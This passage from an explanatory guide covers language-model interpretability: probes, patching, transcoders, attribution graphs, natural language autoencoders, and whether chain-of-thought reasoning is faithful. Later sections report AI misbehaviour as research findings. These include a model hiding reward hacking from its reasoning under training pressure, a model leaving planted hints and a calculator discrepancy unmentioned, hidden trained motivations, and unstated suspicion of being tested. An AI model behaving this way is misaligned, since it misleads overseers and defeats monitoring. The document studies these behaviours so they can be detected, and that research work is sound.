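These methods are easiest to apply to language models when the output is a single label, such as whether an email is a complaint. The inputs are words or tokens, and the software leaves some out and records how the probability of the label changes. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes an anchor for text as a list of words that keeps the label the same when the rest of the text varies. A long written answer has no single score to explain, so the developer has to choose one, such as the probability the model gives to a particular sentence.

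The known failures carry over too, and some probably get worse. Words depend heavily on their neighbours, so deleting half of them leaves text unlike anything people write, an unrealistic input like the impossible applicants. A prompt of 500 tokens has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible subsets, so any Shapley values will be rough estimates. Tokens also resemble pixels more than columns in a table, and Bilodeau and colleagues found no method that worked well on pixels. Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to future work.

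Retrieved documents are more promising as inputs because there are few of them and each makes sense on its own. If a bank's assistant answers a question using four documents, the bank can run the model on all 16 combinations and calculate exact Shapley values. Suppose two documents, A and B, both state the correct fee. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.20 with neither document and 0.90 with either or both. Removing just one of them changes nothing, so a developer who tested them one at a time might conclude that neither mattered. The Shapley calculation gives A and B each ½ × 0.70 + ½ × 0 = 0.35. The remaining 0.20 is how likely the model was to give the answer without any document.

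The bank can do this only if it stored the documents and can obtain probabilities from the model, which some suppliers don't provide. A large share shows only that a document affected the answer. If the document says that students are exempt from a fee and the assistant tells everyone they are exempt, the document will still get most of the credit, although the model misread it.

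## Tracing the computation inside a language model

Shapley values can show that a bank's assistant relied on a document about student fees, but not how it came to tell every customer that they were exempt. The model may never have registered the word "students", or it may have registered it without using it. To find out which, a developer needs access to the model's weights and must examine the activations between the document and the answer.

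A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and adds to it at every layer. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes the information at each token separately. Most of the methods below read or change the residual stream at a chosen layer and token.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. The developer runs the model on labelled texts, saves the activations at one layer and token, and fits a formula such as:

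p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The function σ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. For the bank's assistant, the labels could record whether each document limits an exemption to students. If the probe then classifies new documents correctly, the activations at that point contain this information.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, used probes to study an agent (a language model that acts in a series of steps) that clicked and typed on live websites. At each step the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received a list of the available actions, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. It often tried to use a search box that the page didn't have. The researchers trained a probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model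 had written anything. Given one invented action and one valid one, the probe ranked them correctly 80% of the time. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports similar early signals, in two other open models, of whether an agent needs a tool and how risky the tool call is.

A probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. If the web agent invented more actions on cluttered pages, for example, the probe might simply have detected clutter. One way to check is steering, which adds the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs to see whether its behaviour changes. Steering corrected 85% of the invented actions and disrupted 7% of the valid ones. At those rates, steering all 2,071 actions would correct about 570 and disrupt about 100.

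The direction therefore influences what the agent writes. But it lost much of its effect when the researchers slightly changed how the prompt listed the actions, so it seems to depend partly on the prompt's format. A developer who relies on a probe should test it again whenever the prompt changes.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether the activations at a particular layer and token affect the output. It needs two runs that differ in one respect. Suppose a model answers "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is and "Rome" when asked about the Colosseum. The developer saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then repeats the Colosseum run, overwriting the activations at one layer and token with the saved ones. If the answer changes to "Paris", the activations there carried information that decides between the two answers. Repeating this for every layer and token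 shows where that information is at each layer.

For the fee assistant, the two runs could use documents that differ only in whether they exempt "students" or "customers". If patching changes the answer at early layers but not at later ones, the developer knows roughly where to look next.

In a common variant, researchers corrupt part of the input with random noise and then restore the original activations one place at a time. Aghzal and colleagues used this to investigate why their agent wrote "Search". The average probability of "Search" was 0.67 with noise in the task description but only 0.33 with noise in the list of actions, so the list clearly mattered. Restoring the residual stream recovered as much as 0.36, but only at the last of the model's 28 layers, where nearly everything that determines the output has already been combined. Restoring any single attention layer recovered at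 most 0.075, and any single MLP at most 0.067.

This result proves that the list influenced the output, but not which feature of the list led the agent to search. Each patching result also applies only to the runs the researchers compared, so a developer needs many pairs of runs to support a general claim.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Probes and patching require developers to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead searches the activations for recurring patterns, which developers can then examine as possible internal features. Examining individual units rarely works, because most units respond to several unrelated things. Researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many of them.

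A sparse autoencoder converts the activations h into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, most of which are zero. It then uses f to rebuild the activations as ĥ. Training minimises:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × S(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activations. S(f) is a penalty that grows as more features become active, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. For one token, the autoencoder might rebuild the activations from features for "Texas", "place name" and "factual statement". If λ is too low, the autoencoder rebuilds the activations accurately but uses too many features for anyone to read, while if λ is too high, the list of features is short but leaves out information the model needs.

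Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that this training doesn't reward features for being understandable to people. A person or a language model has to name each feature afterwards by reading the texts where it is most active. A name can fit all those texts and still describe something that only tends to accompany what activates the feature. The autoencoder therefore supplies a list of candidate features, and a developer has to change a feature to see whether it affects the output.

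A transcoder imitates a step of the model's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point. It takes the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output using features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) found transcoders at least as good as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and readability, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The main advantage of transcoders is that a developer can trace the connections from features in one layer to those in later layers.

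At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The objective again combines rebuilding error and sparsity:

loss = Σₗ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c × ‖Wₗᵢ‖ × aₗᵢ)

In this formula, yₗ is the real MLP output at layer l and ŷₗ is the transcoder's prediction. The strength of feature i in layer l is aₗᵢ, Wₗᵢ contains the weights through which that feature affects the outputs, and c is a constant. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, making an already strong feature stronger barely increases the penalty, while activating many extra features increases it a lot.

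Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs produces a replacement model that people can study in place of the original. The replacement for a small 18-layer model was often a poor copy, matching the original's most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded prompts where the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

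### How a model gets from Dallas to Austin

An attribution graph uses the replacement model to trace a single output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out that the state was Texas and then recalled its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

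The researchers first record which features are active on the prompt. They keep the attention patterns exactly as they were in the original model, and add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one. With these corrections, the replacement produces the same output as the original on that prompt. The strength of the connection from a source feature s to a target feature t is:

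A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is how active the source is, and w(s→t) is how much each unit of that activity adds to the target's input. If a "Dallas" feature had an activity of 5 and a weight of 0.4 to a "Texas" feature, it would add 2 to the "Texas" feature's input. The contributions from all sources add up to the target's total input, so the researchers can compare them directly.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Removing the least influential parts typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. That still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers then read the features and manually group those with related meanings.

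In the simplified Dallas graph, the "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group, and a "capital" group activates another that promotes saying the name of a capital. The "Texas" group and the capital-name group together promote "Austin". The researchers also found evidence of a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

The graph describes the replacement model, so at this point it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed or replaced groups of features in Claude itself.

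| Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, while "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model writes something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model writes "Sacramento" |

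The researchers found the California features by tracing the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. They chose all the names and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. The swap is the most convincing test because, if the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, replacing the Texas features with the California ones would not have produced California's capital.

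Lindsey and colleagues used their graphs to find the two parallel paths Claude took to add 36 and 59, but they say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those show only a small part of what the model computes. A developer who traces a surprising answer should expect to fail more often than not, and should test any explanation the graph suggests before reporting it.

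### Automating the description of a graph

Somebody has to read and group the features for every new prompt. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this work. It traces ordinary MLP neurons, so it doesn't need a transcoder. For each neuron, it calculates how much every input token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely output token. It then groups neurons with similar inputs and effects.

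A language model proposes several descriptions of each group. Another model reads only a description and the texts, and predicts which tokens activate the group or how the group affects the output. The software keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the true values. This check is useful because a vague description such as "relates to geography" would predict little.

Arora and colleagues compared the language model's descriptions with a human expert's on eight groups that researchers had previously assembled by hand for the Texas example. For what activates a group, the language model's descriptions averaged 0.774 and the expert's 0.779. For a group's effects on the output, the language model's scored 0.812 and the expert's 0.648. The comparison probably favours the software, since it could choose the best of 20 descriptions and a language model did the scoring.

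They then ran the whole process on Llama 3.1 8B, which gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Silencing a group that the software had named "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Silencing the "Dallas Texas" group reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. These effects fit the descriptions, but "Austin" remained the top answer without the "Dallas Texas" group, so other parts of the model must also carry some of the information. Most groups had little effect when silenced individually. The researchers also found groups that influenced whether the model gave harmful medical advice.

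ADAG reduces the labour but still leaves some decisions to people. For example, Arora and colleagues chose to use 64 groups. A different number could merge two steps of the computation or split one step between several groups.

### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary English instead of building a graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method, which uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations for a single token and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activations from this description alone.

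The rebuilding error scores the description. The verbalizer learns to write descriptions that lead to smaller errors, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately from whatever the verbalizer writes. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activations, ĥ is the rebuilt version and h̄ is the average activations over many texts. A score of 0 means the rebuilt version is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. Their autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

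A description can score well without making sense to a person. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, and later penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. In some early experiments without the initial training, the descriptions turned into garbled text even as the score improved.

The descriptions have helped researchers find faults. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The researchers then suspected the training data, and found that it contained prompts translated into English but paired with replies in the original language.

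In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested that Claude had already worked out the answer and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this explanation. At present, the best way to use natural language autoencoders is probably to let them suggest explanations and then check those with another method.

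Editing a description can also change what the model does. When Claude was writing a couplet that would end in "rabbit", the researchers replaced the description's rabbit-related words with mouse-related ones. They rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. This worked about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse".

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also describes a game in which an automated auditor tries to identify a hidden motivation that researchers trained into a model. Without access to the training data that created the motivation, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder, and in under 3% with other interpretability tools but no autoencoder.

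The descriptions also suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested more often than it said. They mentioned testing on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations on Claude's website. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to seem more realistic. The descriptions mentioned testing as often or less often for the rewritten prompts. Šekrst and Geld object that the same pattern would appear if the activations tracked artificial wording or a benchmark's format, whether or not the model believed anything about being tested.

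### When a description is wrong

The descriptions often include invented details. For the couplet about a rabbit, the verbalizer's description mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. A developer can catch this error by checking the text, but has no equivalent way to check a claim about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

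Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem lies in the score, because a description can contain enough information to identify a set of activations without correctly explaining what they do. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions identified the right activations among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev concluded that the high figure mostly showed that the training had worked, not that the descriptions were good.

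In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report mixed evidence on whether descriptions trained to allow a model's activations to be rebuilt also explain them. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess facts about writers, such as their native language. The model guessed more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the writers' text, so the descriptions revealed information that was in the activations but missing from the model's direct guesses. But after early improvements, further training made the descriptions worse at revealing how the model solved maths problems, even though the score for rebuilding activations kept rising. This would be expected if rebuilding activations and explaining them are different tasks.

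Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training that used a language model to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague instead. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective so that a description has to account for the whole range of activations it could refer to. This slowed the growth of invented details in three families of open models.

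A more practical test is whether the descriptions help anyone predict what the model will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected mistakes that models made on realistic prompts and tested which edits prevented them. One prompt contained a computer function whose inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

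Karvonen and colleagues then used another language model to predict whether particular edits would change a behaviour. Some predictors received only the original prompt and reply, while others could also use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but those from the natural language autoencoder explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

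The predictors could not change activations, so this result doesn't apply to patching or to the interventions that test an attribution graph. It also doesn't contradict the auditing game, because a motivation that researchers trained into a model can stand out in the descriptions as an idea absent from the prompt. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt. For the bank's fee error, it would be better to start by editing the document and rerunning the assistant. Karvonen and colleagues ran this kind of experiment in their automated investigations for about $1 to $2 per behaviour.

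### What the traces miss

An attribution graph does not explain all of a model's computation. Error nodes show how much the transcoder missed but not what it missed. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completed the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group" when the prompt already supplied the N. In their graph, the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence. They suspect it mainly affected where the model directed its attention, which the graph could not show.

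The replacement model may also reach the same output by a different route. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful* describes experiments on a toy model with a known computation. The transcoder replaced a calculation with several steps with a sum of single steps, which the sparsity penalty encouraged because fewer features were active. In the Dallas example, a transcoder could in principle have learned a feature that went straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", giving the correct output but leaving Texas out of the graph. The swap with California supports the Texas step, but the absence of a step from a graph doesn't prove that the model skipped it. Researchers can trace models trained to be sparse without a replacement, so those models don't have this problem.

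The work also grows quickly with the length of the text. An attribution graph explains one token, and a reply may contain thousands. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal computation with its written reasoning in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, but traced only selected tokens because tracing all of them would have taken too much computation. Natural language autoencoders generate about 500 tokens to describe the activations for a single token, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

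These difficulties occur together in agents. Aghzal and colleagues tried to correct invented actions by strengthening or weakening the parts of the model that seemed responsible. Their best combination of changes fixed 8.9% of the invented actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Steering had fixed 85%, so the researchers could largely control the behaviour but not explain it. Using ready-made sparse autoencoders, they found no interpretable features that guided the inventions, possibly because autoencoders learn mainly from ordinary text, which contains few examples of agents choosing actions.

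The cause also varied from step to step. In about half the valid steps, the agent had used the same value before and could recover it from its history, so corrupting the list of actions didn't change its decision. Patching was difficult because two steps from different websites have little in common. The researchers tried to create matched pairs by deleting the action the agent had chosen, but the agent invented an action only 38% of the time, and the two runs then diverged.

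Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues found in *From Features to Actions* (2026) that feature attribution was also unreliable for diagnosing failures in agents. Checking the log of each agent's actions was more informative. Agents were 2.7 times as likely to lose track of the state of their task in failed runs as in successful ones. When an agent fails, a developer should therefore read its log first, and examine activations only if a particular step in the log needs explaining.

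### What developers can run on open models

| Task | Available software | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Build an attribution graph and test it by changing features | The free *circuit-tracer* library | Gemma 2 2B, a 1-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen3 4B |
| Group and describe the parts of a graph | The code from Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B |
| Describe activations in English | Code and trained autoencoders from Anthropic, and code from Bazzani and Mossing | Several open models, including Qwen3 8B |
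| Find out which prompt edits change a behaviour | The code from Karvonen and colleagues | Five open models, from 8 billion to 397 billion parameters |

The easiest place to begin is the website Neuronpedia, where visitors can try natural language autoencoders without installing anything. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a collaboration with Anthropic there in *Natural Language Autoencoders*. The *circuit-tracer* tool computes the connections in attribution graphs, displays them in a browser and lets developers set features to new values. Neuronpedia lists the models it supports, all of which are small. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes how Goodfire, an outside team, reproduced the method.

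Probes and patching require access to the model's activations but no special software, and training a probe takes little compute on most open models. Training a natural language autoencoder takes much more. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. A beginner would do better to repeat the Dallas experiment on a small model, because the correct intermediate step is obvious and a failed intervention is easy to recognise.

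## Whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted as an explanation

Anyone can read a language model's chain of thought, whereas tracing a single token of its reply takes special software and often fails. Before telling a customer that she must pay a fee, the bank's assistant might write, "The document exempts students. She hasn't said she is a student, so the fee applies." This reasoning explains the answer only if the model used it to reach that answer. The model might have given the same answer without it, though a loan officer would naturally take it as the reason.

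### Working notes and stories told afterwards

A standard transformer computes each token using a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it has to write something. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so it can write down an intermediate result and use it later, as a person does with pencil and paper. Suppose a customer asks what it would cost to repay her loan early, and the charge depends on the balance, the interest rate and two dates. The model may have to write down the balance before it can work out the charge. If changing the written balance would change the answer, then the model is using that text to compute the answer.

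A model doesn't need to write out its reasoning to answer an easy question. If the fee rule is simple, the model's activations may determine the answer before it writes any reasoning. A model trained to show its steps will still write some, but they may be a plausible justification for an answer it had already reached.

A chain of thought can be faithful in some respects and unfaithful in others. A model might lean towards an answer from the start, write four steps and use only one of them, to correct a detail. Even that step can leave out something else that affected the answer, such as a customer's name. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a particular step affected the answer, or whether the text mentions a particular influence, than to call the whole chain faithful or unfaithful.

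*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models may rely less on their stated reasoning than smaller ones, and other evidence that reasoning may become more faithful on harder tasks. These findings can be reconciled if a model's reliance on its reasoning depends on how hard the task is for that model. A larger model can answer more questions without written reasoning, so more of the reasoning it writes is optional.

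### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out an influence by adding one deliberately. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In most of them, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned that the hint had probably affected the answer.

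A bank could test a model's written reasoning by adding "the branch manager recommends refusal" to some loan applications. If the added line turns approvals into refusals but the reasoning includes only income as a reason, it has left out a cause. The bank would need to run each application several times with and without the line, because a model's answer can also change by chance.

The hint test can reveal that a model left an influence out of its written reasoning, but the rest of that reasoning may still be true. For example, the model might use a hint only to choose between two answers that its written steps had left open. The test also covers only the influences that somebody thought to plant. Both models date from early 2025, so their percentages are a poor guide to current models.

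### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Researchers can also interfere with the reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small open models and four kinds of two-option question. The models had to spot anachronisms, decide whether a conclusion followed from its premises, judge whether behaviour was socially acceptable, and say whether a sentence about sport was plausible. For each of the 20 pairings of model and task, the researchers sampled 50 correct answers.

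First, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the model changed its answer in at most 20% of cases. Both exceptions involved the sports questions, where Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers. The researchers conclude that the answer usually did not depend on the written reasoning. That is fair, but the change rate can understate how often it did. A model guessing between two options would keep its original answer half the time by chance, so a 20% change rate could mean that the model was guessing in as many as 40% of cases.

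Next they inserted a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, every model switched its answer more than half the time, even though reasoning had barely improved accuracy there. The models could do without their reasoning on these questions, but they often followed it when it was wrong. Either test alone could mislead a developer, who would probably conclude from the ellipsis test that the reasoning had no effect on the answer, or from the planted mistake that it controlled the answer.

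It isn't obvious how a good model should handle mistakes in its written reasoning. Cox and colleagues note that a model that gives the right answer despite such a mistake may be doing what users want, but its reasoning is then unfaithful as an explanation of the answer. A bank that trained its assistant to ignore errors in its written reasoning could get better answers but worse explanations.

Both interventions treat the reasoning as a block. Wei and colleagues offer a method called AttriCoT, which estimates how much each part of a prompt and its reasoning influenced every later part. The developer first divides the text into units, such as sentences. The method removes one unit at a time, runs the model on what remains and records how the probability of each later unit changes. It then fits a linear model:

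log P(target unit) ≈ c + Σ (importance of earlier unit i × presence of unit i)

Presence is 1 if the unit is in the text and 0 if AttriCoT has removed it, and c is a constant. The software averages the log probability over the tokens in each unit so that long and short units are comparable.

Suppose the bank's assistant tells a customer that she is exempt from a fee. Its reasoning includes "She mentioned her university course" and "The bank values all its customers." With the full text, the answer has an average log probability of −0.2 per token. Without the first sentence, this falls to −1.6, which gives that sentence an importance score of 1.4. Without the second, it falls only to −0.25, a score of 0.05, so the sentence about valuing customers has almost no effect on the answer's probability.

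A prompt and reply with 40 units need about 40 runs, because each run shows the effect on every later unit at once. The model doesn't have to generate any new text, but the developer needs the probabilities of the existing tokens.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models and five datasets. They scored each method by how the output's probability changed as they removed the units it ranked as important. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, AttriCoT scored up to 15% to 30% higher than an earlier method that masks sentences, depending on the model, and up to 70% to 165% higher than prompting a language model for the importance scores. The second result is a reason not to trust a language model's answer about which steps mattered without checking it.

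As with retrieved documents, removing one unit at a time can make repeated information look unimportant. A version of AttriCoT that also removes random pairs can catch some of these cases, but it takes twice as much computation. The method also gives no information about the activations between one sentence and the next. It could show that the assistant relied on "She mentioned her university course" but not why the model wrote that sentence.

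### Finding the answer before the reasoning starts

If the activations contain an answer before the model starts to reason, a probe may be able to find it. Cox and colleagues looked at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Let's think step by step". Using 500 training questions, they averaged the activations at this token separately for runs that ended in "yes" and runs that ended in "no", then subtracted one average from the other. They scored 500 new questions by how closely the activations pointed in the direction of this difference. The table shows their results, averaged over the five models. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

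| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 |
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 |
| Sports plausibility | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.748 |

On the first two tasks, reasoning hardly affected accuracy and the probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly. On logical deduction, the models seem to have worked out more of the answer as they wrote. On the sports questions, reasoning helped about as much as it did on logical deduction, yet the probe could usually predict the answer in advance. The models may have started out strongly inclined toward an answer and sometimes corrected it.

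The researchers then steered the models in the probe's direction, which changed more answers than steering them equally hard in a random direction. The written reasoning often changed to support the new answer. In one case, a model that had been correct about a sentence involving Lionel Messi gave the wrong answer after steering and justified it by writing that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model wrote true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. A reader can catch an invalid conclusion by checking the logic, but needs outside knowledge to catch a false claim like the one about Messi.

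The steering is weaker evidence of early commitment than the probe results might suggest. The researchers applied it at every token of the model's reasoning and answer, so it pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" throughout instead of changing only an early decision. In a model trained for reasoning, steering in either direction changed few answers. The five main models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and the questions had only two possible answers. The results are most relevant to short questions like "Am I eligible?" and do not justify assuming that the written reasoning in a long calculation does not affect the answer.

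Shen and colleagues compare a model's written reasoning with an attribution graph of its computation. Their software selects a few tokens from each sentence, favouring places where the model was uncertain and where a different token would change what followed. It traces the features behind those tokens and turns each trace into a short list of numbers. It uses these lists to build a graph of how the sentences relate inside the model. It then builds a second graph from the average activations for each sentence as the model wrote it. The unfaithfulness score is the distance between the two graphs.

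This approach separates faithful reasoning from correct reasoning, which detectors that use only the text tend to confuse. A model can write flawless reasoning that it never used. Shen and colleagues report that their score detected unfaithful reasoning better than existing methods on four datasets. But the datasets' labels rely on observable signs of unfaithfulness, because nobody has a complete record of what the models computed. A developer can therefore use a high score to decide which replies to examine, but still has to find out which sentence is wrong.

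### Rewarding the reasoning text

Training partly determines how informative a model's written reasoning is. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere, describes readable reasoning as an opportunity for safety that developers could easily lose. It acknowledges that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed even when people read the reasoning. It recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, which is how well an observer can identify what a model is doing, such as whether it is about to cause harm.

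Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. An observer can still spot a serious problem from reasoning that omits half of what led to an answer. An applicant who was refused a loan needs a fuller account, because the omitted half may contain the reason for her refusal.

The most direct way to make a model's written reasoning less reliable is to reward the model for how that reasoning looks. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that even rewards for shorter, more readable or more stylistically consistent reasoning could have this effect, and that OpenAI has committed not to put such direct pressure on its most advanced models. A model can earn these rewards by writing better sentences without changing how it reaches its answers.

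Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) measures the damage from pressure on the reasoning text in one small existing training run, separate from any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the analysis at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The researchers looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. Over the run, signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related vocabulary in the reasoning fell by 61%. The model was therefore writing about 70% less of that vocabulary for each sign of hacking.

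The share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is the best evidence that training pressure on the reasoning caused the change. Presumably the model received less reward when its reasoning mentioned a shortcut, so it learned to take the shortcut without mentioning it. This was only one small run, and the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end. Even so, the result is a good reason to hide reasoning from whatever assigns the rewards.

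The same advice applies to a bank that fine-tunes an open model. If its graders mark down reasoning that mentions a customer's postcode, the model may stop mentioning postcodes but still use them. A safer approach would be to reward only the answers and have the system write the customer's explanation separately. The bank can then edit that explanation for tone and reading level without training the model to alter its written reasoning.

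Some training on the reasoning may help, however. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, summarise work with Christos Louizos and David Krueger that adds a training stage to reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, which has a standard definition:

I(C; Y | X) = average of log₂ [ p(y | x, c) / p(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, c is the reasoning and y is the output. The fraction compares the probability of the output given the prompt and the reasoning with its probability given the prompt alone. If an assistant applies a fee in half its replies to a prompt, the reasoning provides one bit of information when it always reveals whether the fee will be applied, and none when it is the same whichever reply follows.

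This objective doesn't need labelled examples or a monitor that the model could learn to satisfy. The researchers tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor: one had learned to compress its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on synthetic documents. All three became easier to monitor. In models whose reasoning had not been degraded, training with the objective helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

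Written reasoning can help a reader predict an output without explaining it. "I will refuse this loan" would let a reader predict the refusal perfectly but gives no reason for it. A story made up after the model had settled on an answer could also score well, as long as it always matched the answer. The improvement in predicting unsafe responses suggests that the method does more than get the model to announce its answers. Researchers could test whether the stated reasons become more faithful by giving the models planted hints before and after the extra training.

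### Pretraining, architecture and model-generated data

Developers can also make reasoning less informative without rewarding the text itself. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (November 2026) examined the influence of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data generated by other models. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for good results.

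The study used two indirect measures. One was how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, since a model that doesn't need to write its reasoning down may not leave a useful record of it. The other was controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about how it writes its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. High controllability is a concern because the text then depends less on what the model needs to write to solve the problem.

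| Influence | Effect that OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Better pretraining, measured by lower perplexity | Models can do more without written reasoning |
| Some changes of architecture | Models can do more without written reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Controllability can increase |
| Model-generated data | Controllability can increase |

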